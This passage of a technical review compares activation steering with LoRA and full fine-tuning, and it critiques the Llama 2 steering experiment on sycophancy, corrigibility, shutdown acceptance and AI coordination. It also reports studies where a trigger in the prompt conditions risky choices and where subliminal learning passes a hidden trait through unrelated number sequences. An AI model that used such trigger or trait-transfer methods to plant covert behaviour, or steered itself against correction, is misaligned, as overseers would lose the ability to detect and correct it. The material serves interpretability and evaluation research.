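Suppose x is a single number, and F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The original block computes x + F(x), which gives 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1, and we want 3 and −2. Fine-tuning the output matrix gives x + aF(x), which is still −1 at x = −1 for any a. The linear edit gives c(x + F(x)), which needs c = 1.5 for the first input and c = 2 for the second. Adding a constant vector also fails because it changes both outputs by the same amount. Combining the weight change with the linear edit, with a = 0.5 and c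 = 2, gives 2x + F(x), which is correct for both inputs. A full model has more dimensions and earlier layers, which may offer ways around these limits.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* therefore proposes joint adaptation, which trains a LoRA update and an activation edit together. When the researchers trained both without constraints, the two parts tended to learn the same change, because their gradients point in similar directions early in training. The researchers then required the two parts to write to orthogonal directions.

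With this constraint, joint adaptation beat a slightly larger rank-16 LoRA update in five of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points. It lost in three, once by 5 points. Its ability to express more functions evidently made little difference on these tasks.

### Turning fine-tuned weights into vectors

A more demanding test of the equivalence is to fine-tune a model, replace the weight change with constant vectors, and see how much of the behaviour remains. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this by multiplying a trained LoRA update by a strength s. They approximate the activation h(x, s) for an input x as

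h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·d(x),

where d(x) is the derivative of the activation with respect to s at s = 0. The average of d(x) over many texts is the steering vector.

Each step introduces an error with a proven bound. The straight-line approximation is off by at most ½Ks², where K measures how sharply the activation curves as the strength s changes, so doubling s can quadruple the error. Averaging introduces an error because d(x) varies between inputs. The mean squared distance between d(x) and its average is at most ½L²Q², where L is the largest distance between any two activations in the set of texts and Q is an upper bound on how quickly d changes with the activation.

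The bound on the averaging error matters more for generalisation. It applies only to the texts used to compute the average, and it loosens as those texts become more varied. A constant vector may therefore reproduce the effect of a weight change well on one kind of input and badly on another.

Kunda and colleagues trained LoRA adapters that made three models answer in elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. They tested each style alone and in every combination. They merged the adapters using a method designed to keep both errors small. The table shows the percentage of replies with the requested style, averaged over the three styles.

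| Model | Vector in one layer | Vectors in all layers | Merged LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |
| Average | 46.4 | 50.3 | 79.9 |

Constant vectors in all layers preserved most of the effect of fine-tuning on Qwen, but only about half of it on Mistral and Gemma. Analogies fell the most, from 76.0 per cent with merged weights to 0.3 per cent with constant vectors on Mistral, and from 61.5 to 0.3 per cent on Gemma. An analogy has to fit the question, so producing one may require a change that varies more with the input than the change needed to produce bullet points.

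### When fine-tuning learns a steering vector

A LoRA update resembles a collection of steering vectors. If aᵢ is a row of A and bᵢ the matching column of B, the update adds Σ bᵢ(aᵢ·z), which is a sum of vectors bᵢ whose strengths aᵢ·z depend on the input. If the strengths hardly vary, the update is nearly a constant vector. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) makes adapters easier to interpret by letting at most k of these vectors act on any input.

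*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found nearly this in several fine-tuned models. Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a fine-tuned model uses information from its training documents to answer prompts unlike those documents. In one task, the model is trained on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. It can then identify the hidden city, such as Tokyo, and answer factual questions about it. In another, the model is trained to choose risky options and then describes itself as inclined to take risks.

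The researchers trained adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and examined the vectors each adapter added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The adapters therefore pushed along one direction even on text unlike their training data, though the strength and sign could vary.

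Steering vectors trained directly on the same examples did as well as or better than LoRA on the risk task, the city task and the function task, in which the model had to describe a hidden numerical function. For cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so they had decided in advance where it would act.

In these experiments, models could learn more than the surface details of their examples even when their weights were changed. The size of the edit mattered more than whether it changed the weights. On the city and function tasks, LoRA in all layers almost completely failed the out-of-distribution tests, while adapters in a single well-chosen layer succeeded at least some of the time. The researchers think the smaller adapters avoided overfitting.

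Training also produced different vectors from subtraction. In the city and function tasks, the researchers subtracted the activation for the code name from the activation for the real thing. The resulting vector worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. Repeated training runs also produced vectors that differed from each other.

A constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In a fourth task, the model had to choose risky options only if a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector added at the last token achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The researchers tentatively suggest that the vector changed which earlier tokens the model attended to, so the trigger took effect when present. Neither this vector nor LoRA passed the out-of-distribution test, in which the model had to report that it had such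 a trigger.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 filtered examples, and the copy became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

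The researchers compared the average shift in activations caused by the teacher's instruction with the one caused by the student's fine-tuning. The two became more aligned during training, but for students trained on ordinary number sequences, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. Adding the student's shift vector to the original model increased its preference for cats, and undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference produced by fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the preference barely transferred.

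Steering the teacher directly had the same effect, even with random vectors. Students trained on the steered teacher's outputs learned to imitate the steering, which the researchers call steering vector distillation.

But the effect depended on how they trained the student. Full fine-tuning failed to transfer the animal preferences in all three models they tested, and it learned steering vectors less consistently than LoRA did. Plain gradient descent also failed, despite reaching a similarly low loss, while Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, succeeded. The data also favoured a vector, because a roughly constant shift in the teacher had produced them. These experiments show that LoRA can recover a steering vector that shaped its training data, and not that fine-tuning on ordinary examples usually comes down to one. (Researchers have also linked linear directions to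 the broad misbehaviour that narrow training sometimes causes.)

### Separating the causes

The difference between editing activations and editing weights explains little by itself, because a trained steering vector can be identical to a bias term. The location of the edit affects what it can change, since an edit after the block can rescale the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Whether an effect fades on unfamiliar inputs depends more on whether the edit is constant or varies with the input. Both LoRA and some activation edits vary with the input.

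Xu and colleagues trained a full weight change, a LoRA update and a steering vector at one layer of each of two models, using the same likelihood and preference losses for all three. As they increased the strength of each intervention, the model's preference for the target concept first rose roughly in proportion and then levelled off, in much the same way in every case. They did not test a distribution shift, so their experiment does not show whether the three would generalise equally well.

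The method of finding a vector can matter even when the vector's form and location stay the same. In single-layer tests by Kunda and colleagues, vectors derived from fine-tuned LoRA adapters with ordinary merging produced the requested styles 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.4 per cent for difference-in-means vectors built from the same datasets. Both were constant vectors at the same layer, so the gap must come from how the researchers computed and scaled them. The test does not show which would work better under distribution shift.

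Generalisation also depends on the number of trained parameters and layers, as the city and function tasks show, and on the format of the examples. The usual comparison is between a difference-in-means vector and full supervised fine-tuning, which differ in the form of the edit, the objective and the number of trained parameters. If steering generalises better, that result alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

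## Designing a fair comparison: the Llama 2 experiment

The claim that steering generalises better than fine-tuning goes back to an experiment on Llama 2 that Panickssery and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They used the same A/B questions about seven behaviours for both methods and scored the resulting models on free-text answers. Fine-tuning increased five of the seven behaviours more than steering did, so the scores favour steering less than the claim implies. The experiment and the argument it started also exposed most of the mistakes that a fair comparison has to avoid.

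### The set-up

The experiment used Llama 2 7B Chat and covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, coordination with other AI systems, corrigibility (accepting correction and changes from people), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and survival instinct. The training sets ranged from 290 questions for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy and hallucination.

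For each behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned the entire model to predict the answer letter, once towards the behaviour and once away from it. They used the ordinary likelihood loss, one pass through the data, plain stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.0001. For steering, they rescaled the seven behaviours' difference-in-means vectors to the same length, then added each one at layer 13 with a strength of +1 or −1.

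GPT-4 then scored answers to 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour from 0 to 10. For six behaviours, the researchers made these prompts by removing the options from held-out A/B questions, so little changed except the answer format. For sycophancy, they wrote new questions on a broader range of subjects. (The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because a high score means that the model accepts being switched off.)

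### The scores

The table shows how far each method moved the average score from that of the untouched model.

| Behaviour | Untouched model | Steering, +1 | Fine-tuning towards | Steering, −1 | Fine-tuning away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.26 | +0.68 | +3.40 | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | +1.88 | +3.67 | −0.52 | −1.22 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | +0.56 | +1.84 | −0.68 | +0.68 |
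| Myopic reward | 1.65 | +2.73 | +1.85 | −1.45 | −0.73 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | +0.91 | +4.11 | −0.47 | −4.75 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | +0.68 | −0.58 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 0.00 | +0.72 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Average | 2.57 | +1.06 | +2.14 | −0.45 | −0.91 |

Fine-tuning towards a behaviour raised the score about twice as much as steering on average. Steering raised it more only on myopic reward and sycophancy. Fine-tuning away from a behaviour lowered the score more than steering on four of the seven behaviours. Its larger average reduction comes entirely from survival instinct. Over the other six behaviours, steering lowered the score by 0.45 points and fine-tuning by 0.27.

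Panickssery and colleagues write that fine-tuning failed to generalise for sycophancy, whereas steering generalised in all cases, but their refusal scores contradict the claim about steering. The refusal vector worked well on A/B questions, where the average probability of the refusing option was 0.74 without steering, 0.89 with the vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. In free text, neither adding nor subtracting the vector moved the refusal score by more than 0.02 points.

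For AI coordination, subtracting the vector raised the score instead of lowering it. This is weaker evidence against steering, because the unmodified model's score was only 0.26 and had almost no room to fall. The rise of 0.32 across 50 answers is also only 16 points in total, which two answers could produce.

The sycophancy result is doubtful too. The model trained to pick the sycophantic letter picked it on only 44 per cent of held-out A/B questions, and the average probability of that letter fell from 0.69 to 0.48. Training had already failed on questions like the training data, so the low free-text score does not show a failure to generalise out of distribution. Hallucination is a better example of that failure. Fine-tuning against it lowered the probability of the hallucinating option from 0.81 to 0.32 but raised the free-text score by 0.68 points, while steering lowered both.

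Sycophancy was also rare before fine-tuning or steering. An average score of 0.58 over 50 answers totals 29 points, which three or four flattering replies could account for. Fine-tuning towards sycophancy removed those 29 points, and steering added 34. The table of scores has no error bars.

The model fine-tuned away from accepting shutdown averaged exactly 0.00, and adding or subtracting the steering vector did not change that. The model fine-tuned towards sycophancy also averaged 0.00. These scores are suspiciously round. Perhaps the models answered every open question in earnest and the judge gave each answer a zero. But a model trained only to produce letters might also answer an open question with a letter or a stock phrase. Someone would have to read the replies to tell which happened.

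### Steering on top of fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues also added the vectors to the fine-tuned models, and found that this improved free-text scores more than A/B scores. They based their suggestion that steering generalises better on this result, not on the changes in the table.

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning had left the A/B scores little or no room to rise. After fine-tuning towards hallucination, the average probability of the target letter was already 1.00, so the vector could not raise it, but the free-text score rose from 5.12 to 5.80. For myopic reward, the A/B probability stayed at 0.99 while the free-text score rose from 3.50 to 6.16. These results show that steering can usefully add to the effect of fine-tuning, but they are poor evidence about which method generalises better.

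Steering a fine-tuned model moved the free-text score further than fine-tuning alone, in both directions, for only three of the seven behaviours. For refusal, adding the vector to the model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its score from 5.34 to 4.42.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the loss for fine-tuning. They expect steering to add less when fine-tuning is better, and suggest a loss that also penalises the unwanted answer. They considered their settings good enough because accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most test sets. Eight of the 14 fine-tuned models reached 90 per cent or more, but three of the others reached only 44, 64 and 70 per cent.

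By contrast, the researchers tried every layer before choosing one for steering. But steering was also at a disadvantage, because the table uses strengths of only +1 and −1, while the sample conversations in the same paper use +2 and −2.

### Turner and Greenblatt

The dispute began before the experiment, in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation*, a post about steering Llama 2. Turner wrote that the vector seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Meta had probably not tried to remove obvious sycophancy, and that training against it would make it go away. Turner predicted that the benefits of the two methods would add together, so that even after fine-tuning a model, developers would find vectors that improved it further with little effort.

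Turner later reported a first version of the experiment, in which fine-tuning changed only layer 15 and Anthropic's Claude 2 judged the answers. Claude rated 8 per cent of the untouched model's answers as sycophantic. Fine-tuning towards sycophancy raised this to 12.5 per cent, steering to 22 per cent, and the two together to 32.5 per cent. The fine-tuned models in this version had learned the A/B task, answering more than 95 per cent of held-out questions correctly. Turner concluded that steering generalised better than normal training and had better sample efficiency, meaning that it achieved more with a given number of examples. Turner based this partly on the argument that fine-tuning's gradients saturate.

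Greenblatt pointed out that the original disagreement was about removing sycophancy, where the results were much less clear. The sycophancy rate fell to 2 per cent with fine-tuning alone, 1 per cent with the vector subtracted, and 2 per cent with both. Turner accepted that there was no room for a further reduction, denied that this refuted the prediction, and offered to repeat the test on harder questions.

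Greenblatt also objected to the comparison, calling training on answer letters and testing on prose "a pretty unnatural way to do the finetuning". A developer who wants less flattery in conversation can train on conversations, which avoids the difficult shift from letters to prose. Direct preference optimisation would be the natural baseline for contrast pairs.

This objection has limits, because nobody can train on every kind of conversation. Greenblatt accepted that generalisation could still be interesting to study, but wanted tests of shifts that developers cannot easily avoid. The main example was a task so difficult that the model's human supervisors make mistakes in the training answers. A useful method would get the model to do the task well without copying those mistakes. Removing the letters from A/B questions has little in common with that problem.

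### Sample efficiency or generalisation?

Greenblatt warned that a comparison on a small dataset may accidentally measure sample efficiency. Suppose that with 500 examples, steering raises a score by 40 points on familiar questions and 30 on unfamiliar ones, while fine-tuning raises it by 20 and 15. Both methods keep 75 per cent of their effect on unfamiliar questions, so steering does better there only because it achieves more with 500 examples. With 5,000 examples, fine-tuning might gain 60 and 45 points and do better than steering on both tests.

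Based on another group's results, Greenblatt accepted that activation methods sometimes need fewer examples than LoRA. Greenblatt had first attributed this to the contrast pairs, but revised that explanation because the same results showed that vectors from unmatched examples also did well.

Yang and colleagues found something like the reversal in the example above. On Gemma 2 9B, with 24 labelled responses per concept, the difference in means improved their combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.21, while LoRA improved it by 0.09. In a separate test with the full 144 responses, LoRA led 0.69 to 0.35. The smaller Gemma 2 2B showed no reversal. LoRA led 0.39 to 0.03 with 24 responses and 0.80 to 0.22 with the full set. Whether the difference in means has an advantage with little data can therefore depend on the model.

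Not all steering methods work well with little data, either. *CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that selects steering directions from a sparse autoencoder by how well they correlate with correct answers. The method needs at least 100 samples and gives stable results only with about 4,000.

Sample efficiency does not explain the Llama 2 results very well. Fine-tuning beat steering on corrigibility and AI coordination, which had the fewest training questions (290 and 360). Sycophancy had 1,000 and was fine-tuning's worst case. But the experiment used only one dataset size per behaviour, so it cannot show whether the ranking would change with more data.

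### The critique in "A Sober Look"

In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) extended the criticism to steering research in general. They argued that many methods become unreliable outside the setting where their inventors tested them, that common tests exaggerate their effects, and that most papers use their own datasets, making results hard to compare.

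They listed four things that evaluations usually lacked: open-ended answers, the probabilities the model assigns to answers, a standard scale across behaviours, and meaningful baselines. Probabilities are useful because generated answers can hide a change. If steering raises the probability of the desired answer from 0.55 to 0.95, a model that always gives its most likely answer will give the same one before and after. When the evaluation included all four, Contrastive Activation Addition was less effective than earlier reports had suggested.

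The Llama 2 experiment already included free-text answers and probabilities for the A/B questions, but it lacked a common scale. The unmodified model scored 0.26 on AI coordination and 4.75 on survival instinct, so a one-point rise means something different for each. The experiment also lacked a well-tuned baseline. For this, Braun and colleagues recommend direct preference optimisation on the same contrast pairs, as Greenblatt had before them.

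They also observed, in steering's favour, that vectors that work in distribution tend to work out of distribution too, so testing a vector in a few contexts may be enough to show whether it is generally useful.

### A protocol for comparing the methods

Steering and fine-tuning should get the same examples, including the unwanted answers, and the same validation questions for choosing their settings. Otherwise a researcher may credit a method with an advantage that comes from its data. Bodin and colleagues, for example, got stronger steering from some safety datasets than from others on the same model. Extra labels are easy to overlook. In the CLAS experiments described earlier, the steering methods used up to 200 labelled prompts that LoRA did not have.

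The fine-tuning baselines should be tuned about as thoroughly as steering, because a weak baseline makes any new method look good. Steering gets a search over layers and strengths, so fine-tuning needs a similar search over learning rates, training lengths and, for LoRA, the rank and the matrices it changes. The comparison should include full fine-tuning, LoRA and a preference loss on the same pairs. Applying the same preference loss to a steering vector would also separate the effect of the loss from the effect of editing activations instead of weights.

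Baselines are still a problem in recent work. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared LoRA with steering methods that change the attention queries, the vectors that help determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. Steering made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful than LoRA did at every training size. But the comparison used one standard LoRA configuration, which changed only the query and key matrices. This kept both edits in a similar part of the model, but a developer could normally train other matrices too. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exhaustive.

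A good prompt belongs among the baselines because it takes almost no effort to try. In A/B tests on Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that a short instruction raised the probability of the target answer more than a vector with strength +1 did for three of seven behaviours. For myopic reward, the probability was 0.81 with the instruction and 0.66 with the vector. The instruction told the model to care only about immediate reward, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might have worked even better.

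The strength of the prompting baseline also varies between models. Turner and Kurzeja at Google DeepMind trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 with a preference loss. In the first version of the model, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10 per cent. In the second version, prompting was much more effective and the vectors no longer beat it. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result largely negative.

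Running each method at several data sizes, say 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, helps separate sample efficiency from generalisation. Each size needs both an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution score. If steering leads only at the small sizes, its advantage is that it needs less data. The evidence that it generalises better is much stronger if it still transfers better once fine-tuning has stopped improving with more examples.

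Researchers should also repeat the experiment at small sample sizes with different random subsets. Yang and colleagues drew five subsets of 24 responses. On Gemma 2 2B, the score for difference in means typically varied by 0.039 from one subset to another, more than its average gain of 0.027, so a single run could have shown an improvement or a loss.

If steering and fine-tuning have different strengths, that difference can be mistaken for a difference in generalisation. To avoid this, a researcher can match their in-distribution effects by adjusting the steering strength until the vector changes the answers to held-out A/B questions as much as fine-tuning does. The researcher can also weaken fine-tuning, for example by stopping early or by multiplying a LoRA update by a number below one. The researcher then keeps both settings fixed and compares the methods on the shifted inputs.

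In five cases in the Llama 2 experiment, the two methods happened to have nearly equal effects. Both moved the average A/B probability in the intended direction, and the sizes of the shifts differed by at most 0.07.

| Behaviour and direction | A/B change, steering | A/B change, fine-tuning | Free-text change, steering | Free-text change, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination, up | +0.45 | +0.50 | +0.68 | +3.40 |
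| Corrigibility, up | +0.27 | +0.29 | +1.88 | +3.67 |
| AI coordination, down | −0.15 | −0.18 | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| Corrigibility, down | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.52 | −1.22 |
| Hallucination, down | −0.42 | −0.49 | −0.68 | +0.68 |

Fine-tuning generalised better in four of the five cases, although the result for reducing AI coordination is weak evidence because the score was already so low. Steering did better on hallucination. These results do not favour steering, but five cases from three behaviours are too few for a general conclusion.

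Steering cannot always match the effect of fine-tuning, because a vector may degrade the generated text before it changes the A/B answers by the same amount. In that case the researcher should report results over the whole range of steering strengths, since a single setting could favour either method.

Before running the test, researchers should state which property of the inputs will change and which behaviours they will count. Otherwise they can choose the most striking result afterwards. The Llama 2 table contains 14 comparisons, seven in each direction, and some would favour each method by chance even if the methods were equally good. Changing one property at a time also makes a failure easier to interpret. The sycophancy test changed both the answer format and the subject matter, so a well-trained model's failure could have come from either change.

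The shift should also be one developers would face in practice. If they could cheaply collect examples from the new setting, the comparison should include a model fine-tuned on those examples.

Measuring only the target behaviour can make a damaging intervention look like the better one. Luo and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on four target behaviours, and steering with Contrastive Activation Addition had a larger effect than LoRA on all of them. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0 per cent to 16.8 per cent with steering and 35.5 per cent with LoRA. The large loss with LoRA may mean that it needed better settings.

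Steered and fine-tuned models need to be tested on the same ability tests, at the settings used for the main comparison. Panickssery and colleagues reported MMLU scores for steered models but not for fine-tuned ones, so we can't tell from their experiment which method harmed the model's abilities less.

**Results for each input.** An intervention can have the desired effect on average but the opposite effect on many inputs. Suppose one edit raises all 50 scores by one point, while another raises ten of them by nine points and lowers the other 40 by one. Both have an average effect of +1, but the second makes most answers worse.

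This happens with real steering vectors. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a vector's effect varies widely between inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors which worked on average often had the opposite effect on individual samples. Researchers should therefore run both methods on the same prompts and publish the change for each prompt, along with the share that moved in the wrong direction. They can also use the paired differences to calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the methods, which the Llama 2 table does not provide.

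## Results of later comparisons

The Llama 2 experiment did not settle whether steering generalises better than fine-tuning. Several groups have since compared the two on newer models, usually alongside prompting. Most tested on inputs that resemble the training data, so they learned how strong each method is, how much data it needs and what it damages, but little about how it handles unfamiliar inputs. The main exception is Yang and colleagues, who built every intervention from English examples and tested it in four other languages.

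### New instructions in the same language

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well a model can work a given concept into its replies. It is a useful starting point because it involves no deliberate distribution shift. It covers 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. Half of the examples are replies that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and the other half are ordinary replies from the Gemma 2 model under test. LoRA and full fine-tuning used only the GPT-4o mini replies. The prompting baseline needed no examples, because a language model wrote an instruction for each concept and the researchers put it before the user's request.

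The researchers tested each concept on ten new English instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result. The table shows the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, from 0 to 2, averaged over two layers per model. The researchers fully fine-tuned only the smaller model, and only for 20 concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
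| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Vector trained with the likelihood loss | 0.04 | 0.02 |

ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. It performed nearly as well as LoRA, while the difference in means performed much worse.

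The difference in means steered the model poorly even though it had captured the concept. It was among the three best methods for detecting it. Given one text with the concept and one without, it scored the first higher about 94 per cent of the time. A direction that reliably identifies a concept can therefore still be a poor way of making a model write about it.

Wu and colleagues later reached 0.65 with the same sort of vector as in the bottom row, after a wide search for training settings, so rankings of this kind may be unreliable.

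### English interventions in four other languages

Yang and colleagues used the concepts and scoring from *AxBench* in their test suite, SteerScope, and generated new training data with DeepSeek-V3.2. Each concept has 72 contrast pairs, in which two replies answer the same instruction but only one contains the concept. They compared 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

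For the language test they used 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept, each available in all five languages. GPT-4o mini scored the replies. If C, I and F are its scores for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, the combined score is

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. Retention, as before, is the average gain in this score in the four other languages divided by the gain in English. The researchers report it only for methods that gain at least 0.1 in English, because dividing by a very small gain gives unstable ratios. The results for Gemma 2 2B include these five methods:

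| Method | Gain in English | Gain in other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.92 |
| LoReFT | 0.877 | 0.694 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.725 | 0.495 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | 0.219 | 0.101 | 0.46 |

Full fine-tuning required a lot of compute, so it was tested on only 13 of the concepts, and the choice of concepts may explain some of the difference between its results and those of the other methods. Even so, the results in the table are the opposite of what the original claim about steering implies, because the simplest steering method started with the smallest gain and lost the largest share of it.

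### Where the difference in means loses its effect

The separate scores show that the steering vector still worked in the other languages. Its effect on the concept score was almost the same as in English, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent. Each cell below gives the change in English, then the average change in the other languages, again for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
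|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 → 1.09 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The combined score can fall sharply even when the concept score does not change. Suppose the unsteered model never mentions the concept, so every reply scores zero. With steering, three out of ten English replies mention it partially (C = 1) and are fully relevant and fluent (I = F = 2). Each of these scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, so the average over ten replies is 0.45. In Korean, three out of ten replies also mention the concept partially, but two of them ignore the user's request and score zero, so the average falls to 0.15. The concept gain is 0.3 in both languages, but retention is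 only 33 per cent.

The concept gain in the experiment was about 0.31, but the combined gain was 0.22 in English and 0.10 in the other languages. If all the replies that mentioned the concept had been relevant and fluent, the combined gain would have been at least as large as the concept gain. Many of these replies must therefore have been irrelevant or not fluent in English, and more of them in the other languages.

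One possible cause is the steering strength. Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best combined score in English and used it for the other languages. If a small model is more easily disrupted in Korean than in English, a weaker vector would have kept more of the combined gain. This is a guess, because they did not retune the strength. They also chose it using the full set of English evaluation prompts, which may have slightly inflated the English gain and so lowered retention.

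Full fine-tuning failed in a different way. Its relevance loss hardly changed between English and the other languages, but its effect on the concept weakened. When only the target behaviour is scored, the difference in means retained 99 per cent of its effect in the other languages, full fine-tuning 75 per cent and LoRA 104 per cent. Since LoRA also changes weights, these figures do not show that editing activations generalises better than editing weights.

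### The larger model changes the order

On Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means did much better.

| Method | Gain in English | Gain in other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.028 | 0.978 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.88 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.592 | 0.494 | 0.83 |
| LoReFT | 0.917 | 0.730 | 0.80 |

In the larger model, the loss in relevance grew from 0.38 to 0.67, but fluency fell less than in the smaller model and the concept gain rose from 0.46 to 0.54. Steering with the difference in means now retained a slightly larger share of its effect in the other languages than full fine-tuning did, although full fine-tuning still had the larger gain there.

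Two other steering methods had high retention on this model but small gains in English. A direction taken from a trained linear classifier had a retention of 1.23 and an English gain of 0.21, and one based on principal components had a retention of 1.02 and an English gain of 0.11. Both remained far below LoRA in English and in the other languages.

A-PSR, a stronger steering method, learns a direction for every layer and lets the strength depend on the activation. Its training uses the same written instruction as the prompting baseline. In the other languages, A-PSR gained 0.87 on the 2B model and 1.13 on the 9B model, more than prompting or LoRA on both, and its retention was 0.92 and 0.96. At the other extreme, FLAS, which uses an auxiliary network to generate the edit from a description of the concept, retained only 0.43 on the 2B model, and its concept gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Steering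 methods thus differ from each other at least as much as they differ from fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning baselines have limits too. LoRA had rank 4 and changed one kind of matrix in four layers. It was trained only on the replies that contained the concept, while the difference in means used both halves of each pair. LoRA's English gain was smaller on the larger model (0.69, against 0.80 on the smaller one), possibly because its settings suited the larger model less well.

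The judge's instructions also do not mention the language of the reply, so a model that answered a Korean request in English could still get full marks, though a user would probably rate that reply lower.

### Effect against side effects

A large gain in concept expression is of little use if the model gets worse at everything else. Yang and colleagues tracked eleven possible side effects, including relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They divided each decline in performance by the range of its scale, so a fall of 0.2 on the two-point relevance scale and a fall of ten percentage points in mathematics accuracy both count as 0.1. They then averaged the results.

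Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. On both models, any steering method that gave a stronger concept effect than prompting also had larger average side effects. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that compute a direction without training generally had the worst trade-offs.

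The result could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in more than 99.8 per cent of the draws for each model no alternative beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89 per cent for the 2B model and 92 per cent for the 9B model. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

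However, a steering vector can produce more of the concept than a prompt can, if the developer increases its strength and accepts the resulting damage. Prompt quality also mattered. On the 2B model, a fixed one-sentence instruction gained 0.60 in English, compared with 0.84 for an instruction that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for the concept.

### Small training sets

Steering's best results come from experiments with little data. With 24 labelled responses per concept, the difference in means beat LoRA on Gemma 2 9B, as described earlier. Full fine-tuning gained more than the difference in means, 0.32 against 0.21, although again on only 20 concepts. On the 2B model the gap was wider, at 0.37 against 0.03. A-PSR beat both, gaining 0.63 on the 2B model and 0.91 on the 9B model. So even with 24 responses, whether steering beats fine-tuning depends on the steering method and the kind of fine-tuning.

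Luo and colleagues report a clearer win over LoRA. Their method steers attention queries. When a model processes a token, it compares the token's query q with a key kⱼ for each earlier token j, and the score q·kⱼ/√d determines how much attention that token gets, where d is the length of the query. Adding a steering vector r with strength λ changes the score by

λ(r·kⱼ)/√d.

This change affects attention only if it differs between tokens, because the softmax cancels any change that is the same for all of them. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give them 88 and 12 per cent of the attention. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, each gets 50 per cent.

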